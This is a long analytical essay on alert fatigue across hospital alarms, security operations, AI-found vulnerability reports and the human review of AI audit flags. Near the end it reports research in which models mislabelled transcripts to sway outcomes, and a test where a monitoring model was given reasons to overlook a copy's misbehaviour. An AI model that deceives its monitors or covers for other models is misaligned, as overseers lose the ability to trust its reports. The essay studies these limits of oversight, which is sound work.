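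By this account, ignoring an alarm is often sensible, and *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) supports this with direct observation. Nurses most often said they left an alarm unanswered because of reassuring context, such as a medical team already in the room. They judged treatment necessary in only 14 of the observed responses, or 7%. If reviewers behave the same way, surplus flags reduce their accuracy only slightly, as long as they can identify serious cases from something other than the flag. The danger is that they miss a rare serious case that looks like all the others, and the study's 50 actionable alarms are too few to show how often nurses do this.

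Adult emergency care shows a similar pattern. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and milder ones after 132 seconds. Responses to severe alarms were one second slower for every 128 extra alarms an hour, and responses to milder ones were one second slower for every 4.8. Under pressure, staff seem to have let milder alarms wait while still responding quickly to severe ones. However, the study did not measure how many alarms each nurse heard, and its data did not show which alarms were false or whether patients were harmed.

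Their interviews with 20 staff point to a reason for unanswered alarms other than fatigue. Nobody had the job of watching the central screens. Most of the staff thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and one physician said an alarm might go unanswered because each person thought it was someone else's problem. The same thing could easily happen at a company that sends its flags to a shared channel.

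Questionnaires about fatigue are a poor substitute for timing how people handle alerts. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Exposure may have little effect, or the survey may have been too small to detect one. People who have given up on alerts may also report no fatigue. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said staff found the alerts in their records system ineffective: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

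### Reminders that doctors dismiss

Electronic health records show alerts on the screen when a doctor opens a patient's record or orders a drug. These interrupt work more directly than an alarm, which a nurse can hear without stopping. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) write that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. They compared two explanations, that clinicians might be overloaded with information and unable to pick out what matters, and that they might become desensitised to any alert they have seen many times.

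Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. The records held 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. About a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the warnings were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen an alert for the same patient that year.

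Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments accepted about as many reminders as other clinicians. But the likelihood of accepting any one reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per appointment, and by a further 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats.

The 30% figure can help in deciding how many flags to show a reviewer. If it applied to a single clinician, two reminders per appointment would produce 1.4 times as many accepted recommendations as one. Three would produce 1.47 times as many, four 1.37 times as many, and six about the same number as one. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders. This pattern fits the bottleneck argument, in which extra warnings eventually reduce the total number that people act on.

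However, the records can't prove that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Ancker and colleagues compared averages across clinicians rather than varying how many reminders each one received. A doctor whose patients have several chronic illnesses will receive more reminders and may have good reasons to postpone some of them. In one contrary result, clinicians who received more drug warnings per appointment were more likely to accept reminders. Acceptance also doesn't measure whether clinicians judged reminders correctly, because many overrides are justified.

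Ancker and colleagues found little support for the desensitisation theory. They followed six reminders from the month when the health centres introduced them, and acceptance did not decline over time. However, they also cite a study in which clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that an alert's age is a smaller problem than its repetition within the same case.

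Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, regardless of workload. Acceptance was so low that it had almost no room to fall, so the data could not show whether more warnings made clinicians less attentive. The data also could not show how many of the overridden warnings a careful pharmacist would have overridden too.

### Attempts to fix it

The clearest test of whether useless alarms harm responses would be to remove them and see if people respond better. Hospitals know several ways to remove alarms. Johansson and colleagues cite studies in which staff cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50% by adjusting the limits that trigger them and preparing patients' skin so that electrodes made better contact. Changing two settings is enough for a patient who triggers 211 alarms an hour.

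Fewer alarms do not automatically mean less fatigue. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default settings of the heart monitors in one intensive-care unit and gave the nurses standard training. They concluded from this pilot that the two measures together were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. This may be because staff notice a reduction only when the remaining alarms become clearly more trustworthy. If 1% of a ward's 1,000 daily alarms are actionable and the hospital removes half of the useless ones, the share of alarms that are useless falls only from 99% to about 98%.

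Teaching people to respond differently seems to help. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared nurses' responses before and after their hospital introduced a handbook. A response counted as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. A before-and-after comparison is better evidence of cause than a single snapshot, but other changes on the unit during that time could also explain the rise. Even afterwards, nurses silenced, delayed or ignored more than half of the alarms or switched them off without investigating.

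*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of newer devices, found 48 studies that examined alerting. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff on some wards disabled the alarms on purpose. The tally shows that hospitals are still reproducing the problem with new equipment, although it counts only the direction of each result, not its size or quality.

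Psychology experiments remain the best evidence that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues cite experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond more slowly. The experimenters chose how often the alarms were false, so workload and illness could not distort the results. But the experiments did not reproduce a twelve-hour shift or the fear of letting a child die. The hospital studies are more realistic but could not control the conditions, and their results conflict on whether the effect persists in hospitals.

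### Security analysts and the 99%

Like hospitals, security operations centres get few useful alerts, but there is much less data about the people who read them. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from a single large centre where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack. An analyst who opened 30 alerts a day at random would see one of these roughly every 330 working days, and could miss something that rare even without being tired.

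A widely repeated figure for security alerts is 99% false positives, which matches the share of non-actionable alarms that Bonafide and colleagues found on their general ward. It comes from the title of a 2022 study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, *99% False Positives: A Qualitative Study of SOC Analysts' Perspectives on Security Alarms*. The researchers asked analysts about their experience and did not audit a sample of alerts to measure the false-positive rate. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, nevertheless cite it among "empirical studies" that report false-positive rates approaching 99%. Four of the seven *CORTEX* authors work for Fluency Security, which sells security software.

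Analysts also use "false positive" for correct alerts about harmless activity. *CORTEX* calls these benign positives, which it defines as suspicious but expected behaviour, and separates them from alerts caused by a flawed rule or bad data. For example, a rule may fire whenever someone creates an account with special privileges. If an administrator creates one for a planned upgrade, the alert is correct, but the analyst will still close it within minutes. A more accurate detector would still raise this alert unless it had information about the upgrade. A company that flags every deletion by its AI assistant will get many such alerts for deletions that users wanted.

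The distinction explains part of the disagreement between the published figures. In the same paragraph as the 99%, Wei and colleagues cite industry reports that put false positives at 40–45% of enterprise alerts. Those reports may count only alerts that were technically wrong, while an analyst who says 99% may count every alert that was not an attack. The reports come from Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, and Enterprise Strategy Group, a market-research firm. Surveys commissioned by vendors deserve caution, since a vendor that offers to reduce alerts benefits from a high figure.

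Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) write in *Cutting the Fuse* that a typical centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, over 51% of them false, although some studies put the false share at 60–80%. They took these commonly cited figures from earlier publications rather than measuring them. Their estimate that a team of ten can process 300 alerts a day is based on what they call their own experience. That allows each analyst about 16 minutes per alert, which is within the range assumed in *From Hype to ROI*, but that range also came from practitioners' experience.

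If both of Wu's figures were right, a team would read about one alert in eight. That team would be overloaded even if its analysts' judgement never declined. The security literature lacks evidence about the alerts that analysts do read. Ndichu and colleagues describe the 2022 study as reporting analysts' perceptions that their decisions get worse under a steady stream of false positives. The analysts know the work well, but tired people are not reliable judges of their own accuracy, and some may blame fatigue for mistakes they would have made anyway.

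Ndichu and colleagues examined 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks or explains security alerts. Only nine used real alerts from a working security centre or tested the software in one. Another 65 relied on public test data, and 13 on limited data or simulation. Only one study tested its method in more than one environment. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that algorithms have advanced faster than their validation in operation, and they advise treating the published results as upper bounds.

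An earlier survey by Tariq and colleagues (2025) grouped this research by whether software decides alone, software gives an analyst more information, or the two learn from each other. Ndichu and colleagues applied that scheme to their 87 studies and put 55 in the group where software decides alone. Only seven let the software adapt to analysts' feedback. Research on alert fatigue has therefore concentrated on removing the analyst from the process, and has rarely measured how analysts behave when they stay in it. If tired analysts wrongly closed real alerts, software trained on their decisions will learn to close them too.

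### Approving what an AI agent does

People who supervise AI agents now get prompts similar to the drug warnings doctors see. A coding agent may ask the user for permission before it deletes a file or contacts a server. The user is usually in the middle of something, wants the work to continue and can clear the message with one keystroke. Doctors ordering drugs are in much the same position, and they overrode more than 99% of the interaction and allergy warnings that Ancker and colleagues examined.

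A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users have stopped reading. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and two of them are dangerous, a perfect supervisor approves 998, or 99.8%, while someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. The difference is too small to notice in a company's usage statistics, although the first person prevents both accidents and the second prevents none. To tell them apart, the company would have to insert harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many the users refuse. The time users spend on each request would be a useful second measure, since nobody can read a long command in half a second.

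Ancker's results suggest that the number of requests per session and the share of repeats will matter more than how many sessions a person runs. An agent that asks twenty times whether it may run the same test gives its user little reason to read the twenty-first request, which might be for something else. Approving the test once for the whole session would remove most of the repeats and lose very little. This conjecture extrapolates from doctors to programmers. An important difference is that a doctor has usually thought about the prescription before the warning appears, while the user of an agent may be seeing the command for the first time.

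### From bedside alarms to transcripts

Hospital results are hard to apply to people who review AI transcripts, mainly because alarms are more urgent than stored transcripts. An alarm may mean that a patient has stopped breathing, so hospital researchers measure delay. A stored transcript doesn't change, so nothing is lost if a reviewer opens it ten minutes later, and the delay is almost no evidence of whether she judged it correctly. Apart from the figures on the alarm handbook, the hospital studies described here do not measure how well people judged the alarms they attended to, which is what the claim about surplus flags concerns.

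The fixed record also lets a reviewer decide when to start, whereas hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a chart for another purpose. Alarms in the Kenyan newborn unit had usually ended within half a minute, but a reviewer can read the whole exchange, consult a colleague and return to it.

A nurse has some advantages over a transcript reviewer. She has met the patient, knows whether the family is in the room, and finds out very soon whether she was right to walk over. The nurses in Philadelphia probably used such knowledge to reach actionable alarms in under a minute. A reviewer who opens a transcript from an unknown user has only the text and the judge's score. If she dismisses a real failure, she may never learn about it, so her sense of which flags deserve attention can drift uncorrected.

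Monitoring live agents is much closer to the hospital case, and sometimes worse. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, while Swedish emergency staff typically needed 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm beeping beside them.

People's tendency to adjust their effort to a source's record seems most likely to carry over to the review of AI findings. Nurses came faster to a patient whose earlier alarm had been serious, and the laboratory subjects slowed down when alarms were usually false. Reviewers will probably do the same with a judge that is right once in a hundred times. This can happen even when they are not overworked, and rest will not restore their trust. The effect of repetition probably carries over too, because automated red-teaming tends to find many versions of one problem, and a reviewer who has closed thirty of them may close the next one for the same reason even when it shows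 something new.

A company can run the earlier test, with known failures planted in long and short queues, more safely than a hospital can, because reviewing a planted transcript doesn't take anyone away from a patient. It should assign reviewers to the queues at random. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 90% of failures caught to 80%, it would need about 200 planted failures in each group. But planting failures makes them less rare, which by itself helps reviewers notice them. Keeping failures as rare as in the example with a million transcripts, at about 0.9% of flags, would mean hiding each group's 200 among about 22,000 flags. At 30 minutes per flag, each group would need 11,000 hours to read them.

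## AI-found software vulnerabilities and the limits of the people who check them

The first premise of the bottleneck argument was that AI produces flags faster than people can judge them. Software security has the best figures for testing this premise, because maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, often count the reports they receive and how many prove real. Several maintainers published such counts in 2026, as did Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which had sent maintainers thousands of reports generated by its AI.

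### How a report becomes a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private data or take over a computer. The finder normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers. A maintainer reproduces the problem, usually by running an input the finder supplied, and works out whether an attacker could trigger it in real use. If so, the maintainer rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical, writes and tests a patch, and releases a new version. The maintainer may also publish an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users can update before attackers learn how the flaw works.

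AI-generated reports of software vulnerabilities are easier to check than most AI safety findings because maintainers can reproduce the bugs. If the reported input crashes the program, the bug exists, however unreliable the reporter is. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model then built a working attack that would let someone forge the security certificate of a bank's website, which leaves a maintainer little reason to doubt the flaw. Most reports contain much less evidence. A crash does not show that an outsider could cause it or gain anything from it, so maintainers have to read the code to find out.

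### Invented reports at curl

The free program curl transfers data over networks, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counts many billions of installations. The project used to pay people who found security flaws, because finding them took time and skill. Then people began to send reports that AI models had made up. Stenberg analyzes one of them in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for a talk in October 2026. The function named in the report did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session that seemed to document the crash was invented.

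A bounty meant to reward days of skilled work can also make it profitable to send made-up reports that take seconds to generate. Suppose one made-up report in 200 slips through and earns $500. Each report is then worth $2.50 on average to the sender, which is too little for a day's research but easily covers the cost of generating the text. The maintainer still has to look for the function, try to reproduce the crash and write a reply. Stenberg describes the burnout that comes from telling people many times a day that a problem is not real. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying bounties and left HackerOne, the platform that hosted its program.

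False reports that look real take more time to reject than obvious inventions. Ellis (2026) writes in *Needle problem?* that a skilled person needs an hour to rule one out. He helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, another company that runs bug bounties. Their designers tried never to dismiss a real vulnerability, so every plausible report got the benefit of the doubt. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, since wrongly dismissing a report can leave a hole open and discourage a good researcher from reporting again. But the queues depended on plausible mistakes being rare, and AI has made them common.

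### True reports in large numbers

Curl mostly stopped receiving invented reports after the bounty ended, but the total number of reports didn't fall. Stenberg's slides describe a low rate of junk and a steady stream of well-written, technically correct reports. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, cites him as saying the rate of security reports had doubled over the past year. Many describe real bugs that are not vulnerabilities, because the tools are good at finding bugs but weak at determining what an attacker could do with them. Several people also run the same tools and report the same flaw. Each report takes curl's team hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

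OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had a similar year. Its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to the project's own account in Infosecurity Magazine. Over twelve months it received a little over 400 vulnerability reports, and 43 of them led to a published CVE. Some of the others were accurate but described problems that the team already understood or that had little practical effect, and somebody still had to read, understand and answer them all. OpenSSL's staff add that an invalid report can take more expert time than a valid one, because it is often harder to show that a flaw can't be exploited than to show that it can.

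Duplicate reports were the main complaint at the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. In May 2026, its founder, Linus Torvalds, called the private list for security reports "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Infosecurity Magazine, people working separately with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Because the list is private, reporters cannot check whether someone else has already reported a flaw, so the maintainers have to identify all the duplicates.

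A smaller share of invalid reports doesn't necessarily mean less work. Ellis heard in a conference talk that Microsoft receives about 10,000 submissions a month, ten times as many as before, and that an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem does not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and fallen to 24%. At today's volume, 24% is 2,400 reports a month, which would take about 15 engineers working full-time at one hour per report. At a tenth of the volume, even the peak rate of 42% would have meant 420.

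Even Google, which has far more money than any of the volunteer projects, closed its reward programme for open-source software to new submissions from 1 October 2026. It will reassess the programme in early 2027. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* attributes the decision to a sharp rise in invalid and irrelevant reports, many of them apparently AI-generated. Eight months after curl ended its bounty, Google was still facing the older problem of false reports. Open-source software as a whole has not moved from bad reports to good ones, and projects that offer money probably attract more of the bad ones.

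These cases support the first premise fairly well, although the published figures mostly cover how many reports arrive rather than waiting times or missed vulnerabilities. In the earlier example, fewer than one flag in a hundred was real, so a reviewer could discard nearly all of them. But if three quarters of the reports in Microsoft's queue need a response, a perfect filter for false reports would remove only a quarter.

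### Project Glasswing, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The aim was to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also ran its own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model and published the results on 22 May.

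| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| The model proposed candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| The model rated the candidate high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked the high or critical candidate | 1,752 |
| The checkers judged it real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| The checkers also confirmed it as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Anthropic sent a high or critical finding to maintainers | 530 |
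| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They reproduced each problem, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report. They rejected 165 of the 1,752 checked candidates as not real, and another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. If the unchecked candidates are like the checked ones, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are both real and serious. That estimate is reasonable, but it would be too high if the firms began with the candidates that looked strongest, which they may have done.

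The rows do not nest perfectly because some maintainers asked to receive findings immediately, without any outside check. Anthropic sent them 1,129, of which the model rated 175 as high or critical. Anthropic's count of 530 relies on the model's own rating for those findings.

The table also shows that the largest backlog by far was at human review, where about 4,450 serious candidates were still unchecked. Another 827 had been confirmed but had yet to reach a maintainer, and 455 had reached one but had no known patch. Even with so many candidates still unchecked, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

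### Why 75 of 530 is not a steady rate

Dividing the last two rows gives 14%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of reports that maintainers fix. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, did the same division with the figures for all severities and called the result "roughly a six percent remediation rate". Those figures were 1,596 reports and 97 patches on the same day, as quoted to a security mailing list in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

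The share of reports that have been patched depends on how old the reports are. Suppose a finder sends 100 reports a week and maintainers patch each one exactly eight weeks later. After ten weeks, maintainers have patched the 200 oldest of 1,000 reports, or 20%. After a year the figure is 85%, even though maintainers are no faster. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, it published early in the 90-day window, so many reports were still recent. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to scan for their patches. Third, maintainers were already overloaded.

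Anthropic reported an average of two weeks to patch a high- or critical-severity bug, which may understate how long repairs take. Such an average can normally include only bugs that have been patched, so it would have left out the slowest repairs, which were still unfinished in May.

Later figures separate these explanations better. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. It had sent 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and maintainers had responded to 3,635 and patched 629. The 1,596 reports that existed on 22 May were by then more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to them, only 39% would be patched. The true maximum is a little higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and may have missed some silent fixes, but the 90-day window can no longer explain most of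 the gap.

In the 23 weeks since May, Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 150 a week and its count of patches by about 23. The number of reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over the same period, the model produced almost 15,000 new candidates, more than twice as many as the outside firms have reviewed in the whole programme. In October, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

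Critics have put the number of fixes lower still. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, with just 15 new ones since early September. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed the project since April. The dashboard gives 629 for the same date as the ledger, so the two evidently measure different things. The ledger reveals a finding's details in stages, which may account for some of the difference. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checks the critique against Anthropic's own numbers, finds part of it sound and part of it a misreading. It also points out that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

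### What counts as real

VulnCheck also asked how 94.2% of findings could be true when Anthropic had marked 1,670 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate covers only findings that an outside firm reviewed, and that it includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A real bug in code that nobody can reach counts as a true positive. In the terms used earlier for flags, the rate measures how many findings are correct but gives little indication of how many are actionable.

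Projects that count differently get very different shares.

| Reports | Share that counted | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed for Anthropic | 94% | A real bug, including duplicates and bugs nobody will fix |
| About 10,000 submissions a month to Microsoft | 76% | Anything that left something to fix |
| 25 Anthropic reports that curl has judged | 24% | A vulnerability |
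| A little over 400 reports to OpenSSL in a year | About 11% | A report that led to a published CVE |

The curl figure comes from a batch of 45 reports that Anthropic sent. Of the 34 that curl has published, it judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be low-severity vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck, and nine still await a verdict. The sample is small, and curl is an unusual target. Stenberg calls it one of the most audited codebases in the world, so serious flaws are probably rare, which lowers the precision of any detector.

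VulnCheck links the batch to OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. Maintainers who sign up get the model's findings directly, before anyone has reviewed them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. This removes a delay for those projects, but the review now takes maintainers' time instead of a security firm's. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified findings to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Anthropic later found that many of its reported findings duplicated each other, and it lowered its totals in November. Some maintainers had presumably spent time on the same bug twice.

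### Companies that fix their own code

Anthropic reports that its business customers used one of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes repairs. Open-source maintainers have patched only 629 since the scanning of open-source code began. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through the full private disclosure process.

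Owning the code makes it easier for a company to check findings. Its engineers can ask the author what a function is for, and don't have to write a report that will persuade a stranger. The company can also stop scanning when its engineers fall behind. Most importantly, it pays its engineers. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an article for the Association for Computing Machinery that contrasts two open-source bodies. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024. The Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. Most users of open-source software pay nothing.

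The clearest success is at Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Both results came through Anthropic, which has an interest in them, but Mozilla's fixes went into a product that anyone can inspect.

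But the 2,100 patches can't be turned into a rate, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many vulnerabilities the customers found, how serious they were or how many companies took part. A larger set of numbers from October is less flattering. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scanning added 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total were high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches have been released so far. That is about 7% of everything found, or 28% of the high or critical vulnerabilities if each patch fixed one of them.

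Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the backlog than it was in May, since even the most recent of the partners' findings were more than two months old. Other caveats remain, since one patch can fix several flaws, a company may sensibly leave minor flaws for a later release, and only 33 organisations supplied data. On balance, money and ownership raise capacity a great deal, and Mozilla's case suggests that they can sometimes raise it enough, but the partners as a group still did not keep pace with what the model found.

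### Judging and fixing are different limits

"Human capacity" covers at least two kinds of work. A project is short of judging capacity if reports wait for someone to decide whether they are real and serious. It is short of fixing capacity if confirmed vulnerabilities wait for a patch. Often the same few people do both jobs, so it helps to add up the hours that each repaired vulnerability costs them:

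hours per repaired vulnerability = J / p + F

Here J is the time needed to judge one report, p is the share of reports that describe a vulnerability worth fixing, and F is the time needed to write, test and release the fix. Dividing by p spreads the time spent on reports that led nowhere across the vulnerabilities worth fixing.

Stenberg says that curl's fixes are usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. If judging a report takes six hours, a fix takes two, and 24% of reports are vulnerabilities, as in the Anthropic batch, then each repair takes 27 hours, 25 of them spent judging reports. A perfect filter that removed the invalid reports would cut the total to eight hours. If another project also spends six hours judging each report, but 90% of its reports are valid and its fixes take 40 hours because they change how two components work together, then each repair takes almost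 47 hours. The same filter would save about 40 minutes. The second project needs more programmers, or reports that arrive with a good patch.

Most of the times here are invented, but the published accounts describe both situations. Curl and OpenSSL describe mainly a judging problem. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down said they needed time to design patches, which is a fixing problem. In Anthropic's own pipeline, the limit was on judging, and relieving it would have moved the queue to the maintainers. If the firms had checked all 4,450 remaining serious candidates overnight in May, and confirmed them at the usual 62.4%, maintainers would have faced some 2,800 serious vulnerabilities on top of the 530 they had already received.

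Judging the findings is also the main cost when a company buys a scan without planning for the results. Stenberg's slides quote Contrast Security, which sells application security tools, on an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take $128,000 of engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. Contrast has an interest in making rival scans look expensive, and the 30 minutes is an assumption, also used in the security cost model for a medium alert. Even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

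AI can shorten both jobs. Anthropic promises to attach a patch or a temporary protection to its reports where possible, and Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. A person still needs to check that a proposed patch fixes the vulnerability and breaks nothing else, so AI replaces some of the fixing work with more checking. TechRadar notes that in some earlier reports, most AI-suggested fixes caused more problems than they solved. Those results may be out of date, because models have quickly improved at finding flaws.

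### Sharing the work of repair

In 2026, the industry's response has concentrated on repairing vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine lists at least five coalitions or projects that companies and foundations announced within about two months. One began after two large American banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, approached Chainguard, a software security company. The banks had access to frontier models and were finding more vulnerabilities in open-source packages than they were equipped to fix. They didn't own the code or employ the people who knew it, though they were not short of money.

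Chainguard's answer, Athena, pools the vulnerabilities that its members find. The company patches them privately and gives members the repaired versions before the flaws become public, then coordinates disclosure to the original projects. Members are therefore protected sooner than everyone else, who must wait for the original project to adopt a fix. Chainguard said in July that Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities, but that figure counts the vulnerabilities received, not those that maintainers accepted.

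IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Paying customers submit a vulnerability in a particular version of a package, and Red Hat decides how serious it is, writes the patch, agrees on it with the original project and delivers a signed copy. The Linux Foundation's Akrites more directly supports the volunteers, with a shared team to handle vulnerabilities and a standard disclosure process. It is also meant to collect findings from the other efforts. Financial firms formed a fourth group, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, and NVIDIA introduced the fifth, the Open Secure AI Alliance.

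The US government's Gold Eagle programme, launched in July, is supposed to produce a national clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A single clearinghouse could combine twenty reports of the same bug into one for the maintainers, which is the help that the Linux kernel's list most obviously needs. If five coalitions and a government office do not share records, they could send maintainers the same bug six times.

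Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, will pay for patching, automating scans and repairs, and designs that eliminate whole classes of attack. TNW (2026) describes the money as credits. Credits for using a model help with tasks the model can do, but they do not pay volunteers for the time they spend reviewing its patches.

Meanwhile, maintainers will have less time to fix the vulnerabilities Anthropic reports. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish high and critical vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, and others after 45. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) explains that a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it private protects users for less time. A serious vulnerability waiting in a maintainer's queue is therefore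 more dangerous than it was two years ago, even if the queue has not grown. The shorter deadline may lead maintainers to fix serious flaws first, but it doesn't give them more programmers, and Anthropic already holds serious reports that have passed the old 90-day limit. The new policy allows exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic will also continue to agree with maintainers on a rate they can handle before sending a project a large batch of findings.

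## Reviewing flags about AI models: red-teaming, audits and monitoring

A company that tests its own AI model, like one that scans its own code, pays its reviewers and can slow the testing when they fall behind. It should therefore be one of the places where AI is least likely to produce flags faster than people can judge them. This still happens at Anthropic, where in early 2026 people read about one transcript for every 500 flags. However, the most serious failures the company has disclosed were in records that had gone unsearched for months, not in that queue.

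### Audits that run themselves

An alignment audit searches a model for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving its users. Petri, an open-source tool that began at Anthropic, automates most of the work. A researcher describes a situation to test, which takes a few minutes. An auditing model then plays the user, simulates the tools that the tested model calls, and steers the conversation over many turns. A judge model summarises the transcript and scores it on more than 30 traits, and the researcher can open the transcripts with the worst scores. Bloom, a related tool from Anthropic, generates many scenarios to measure how often a model shows a single behaviour that the researcher names.

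In September 2026 Anthropic used an audit of this kind to measure what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Staff built 12 scenarios that tempted models into it and ran each one five times per model. A judge scored every transcript from 1 (best) to 10. Reading all 660 transcripts from the eleven models compared would take 330 hours at 30 minutes each. Staff instead read individual transcripts and found that the judge's scores seemed well calibrated. Because the result is an average for each model, scattered errors by the judge have little effect on it, but they matter much more when a reviewer needs to know whether one transcript shows a dangerous failure.

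It is hard to express as a rate how much people have checked these judges. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, bases the company's trust in its AI evaluators mainly on "dozens of hours" of human review. The company's April alignment risk update reports tens of hours spent reading transcripts for its most important scoring systems. Researchers picked a substantial minority of those transcripts at random, by keyword search, or in other ways that did not depend on the judge's scores. Reading only what the judge flagged would reveal its false alarms but not its misses. The researchers found few important misses.

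Tens of hours of review provide limited evidence about rare failures. If researchers spent 50 hours and used a third of them to read randomly chosen transcripts at ten minutes each, they would read 100. If none of those contained a problem, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3% (3/n for a random sample of n items). In a million unflagged transcripts, that would still allow for up to 30,000 missed failures.

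An AI judge's errors may be systematic. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated scenarios in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. Anthropic tested for something similar by having a model monitor another copy of itself and giving it reasons to overlook the copy's bad behaviour. Anthropic saw nothing worrying, but acknowledges that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that another model did most of the grading. Using several judges would reduce random noise in the scores, but not any bias they all share.

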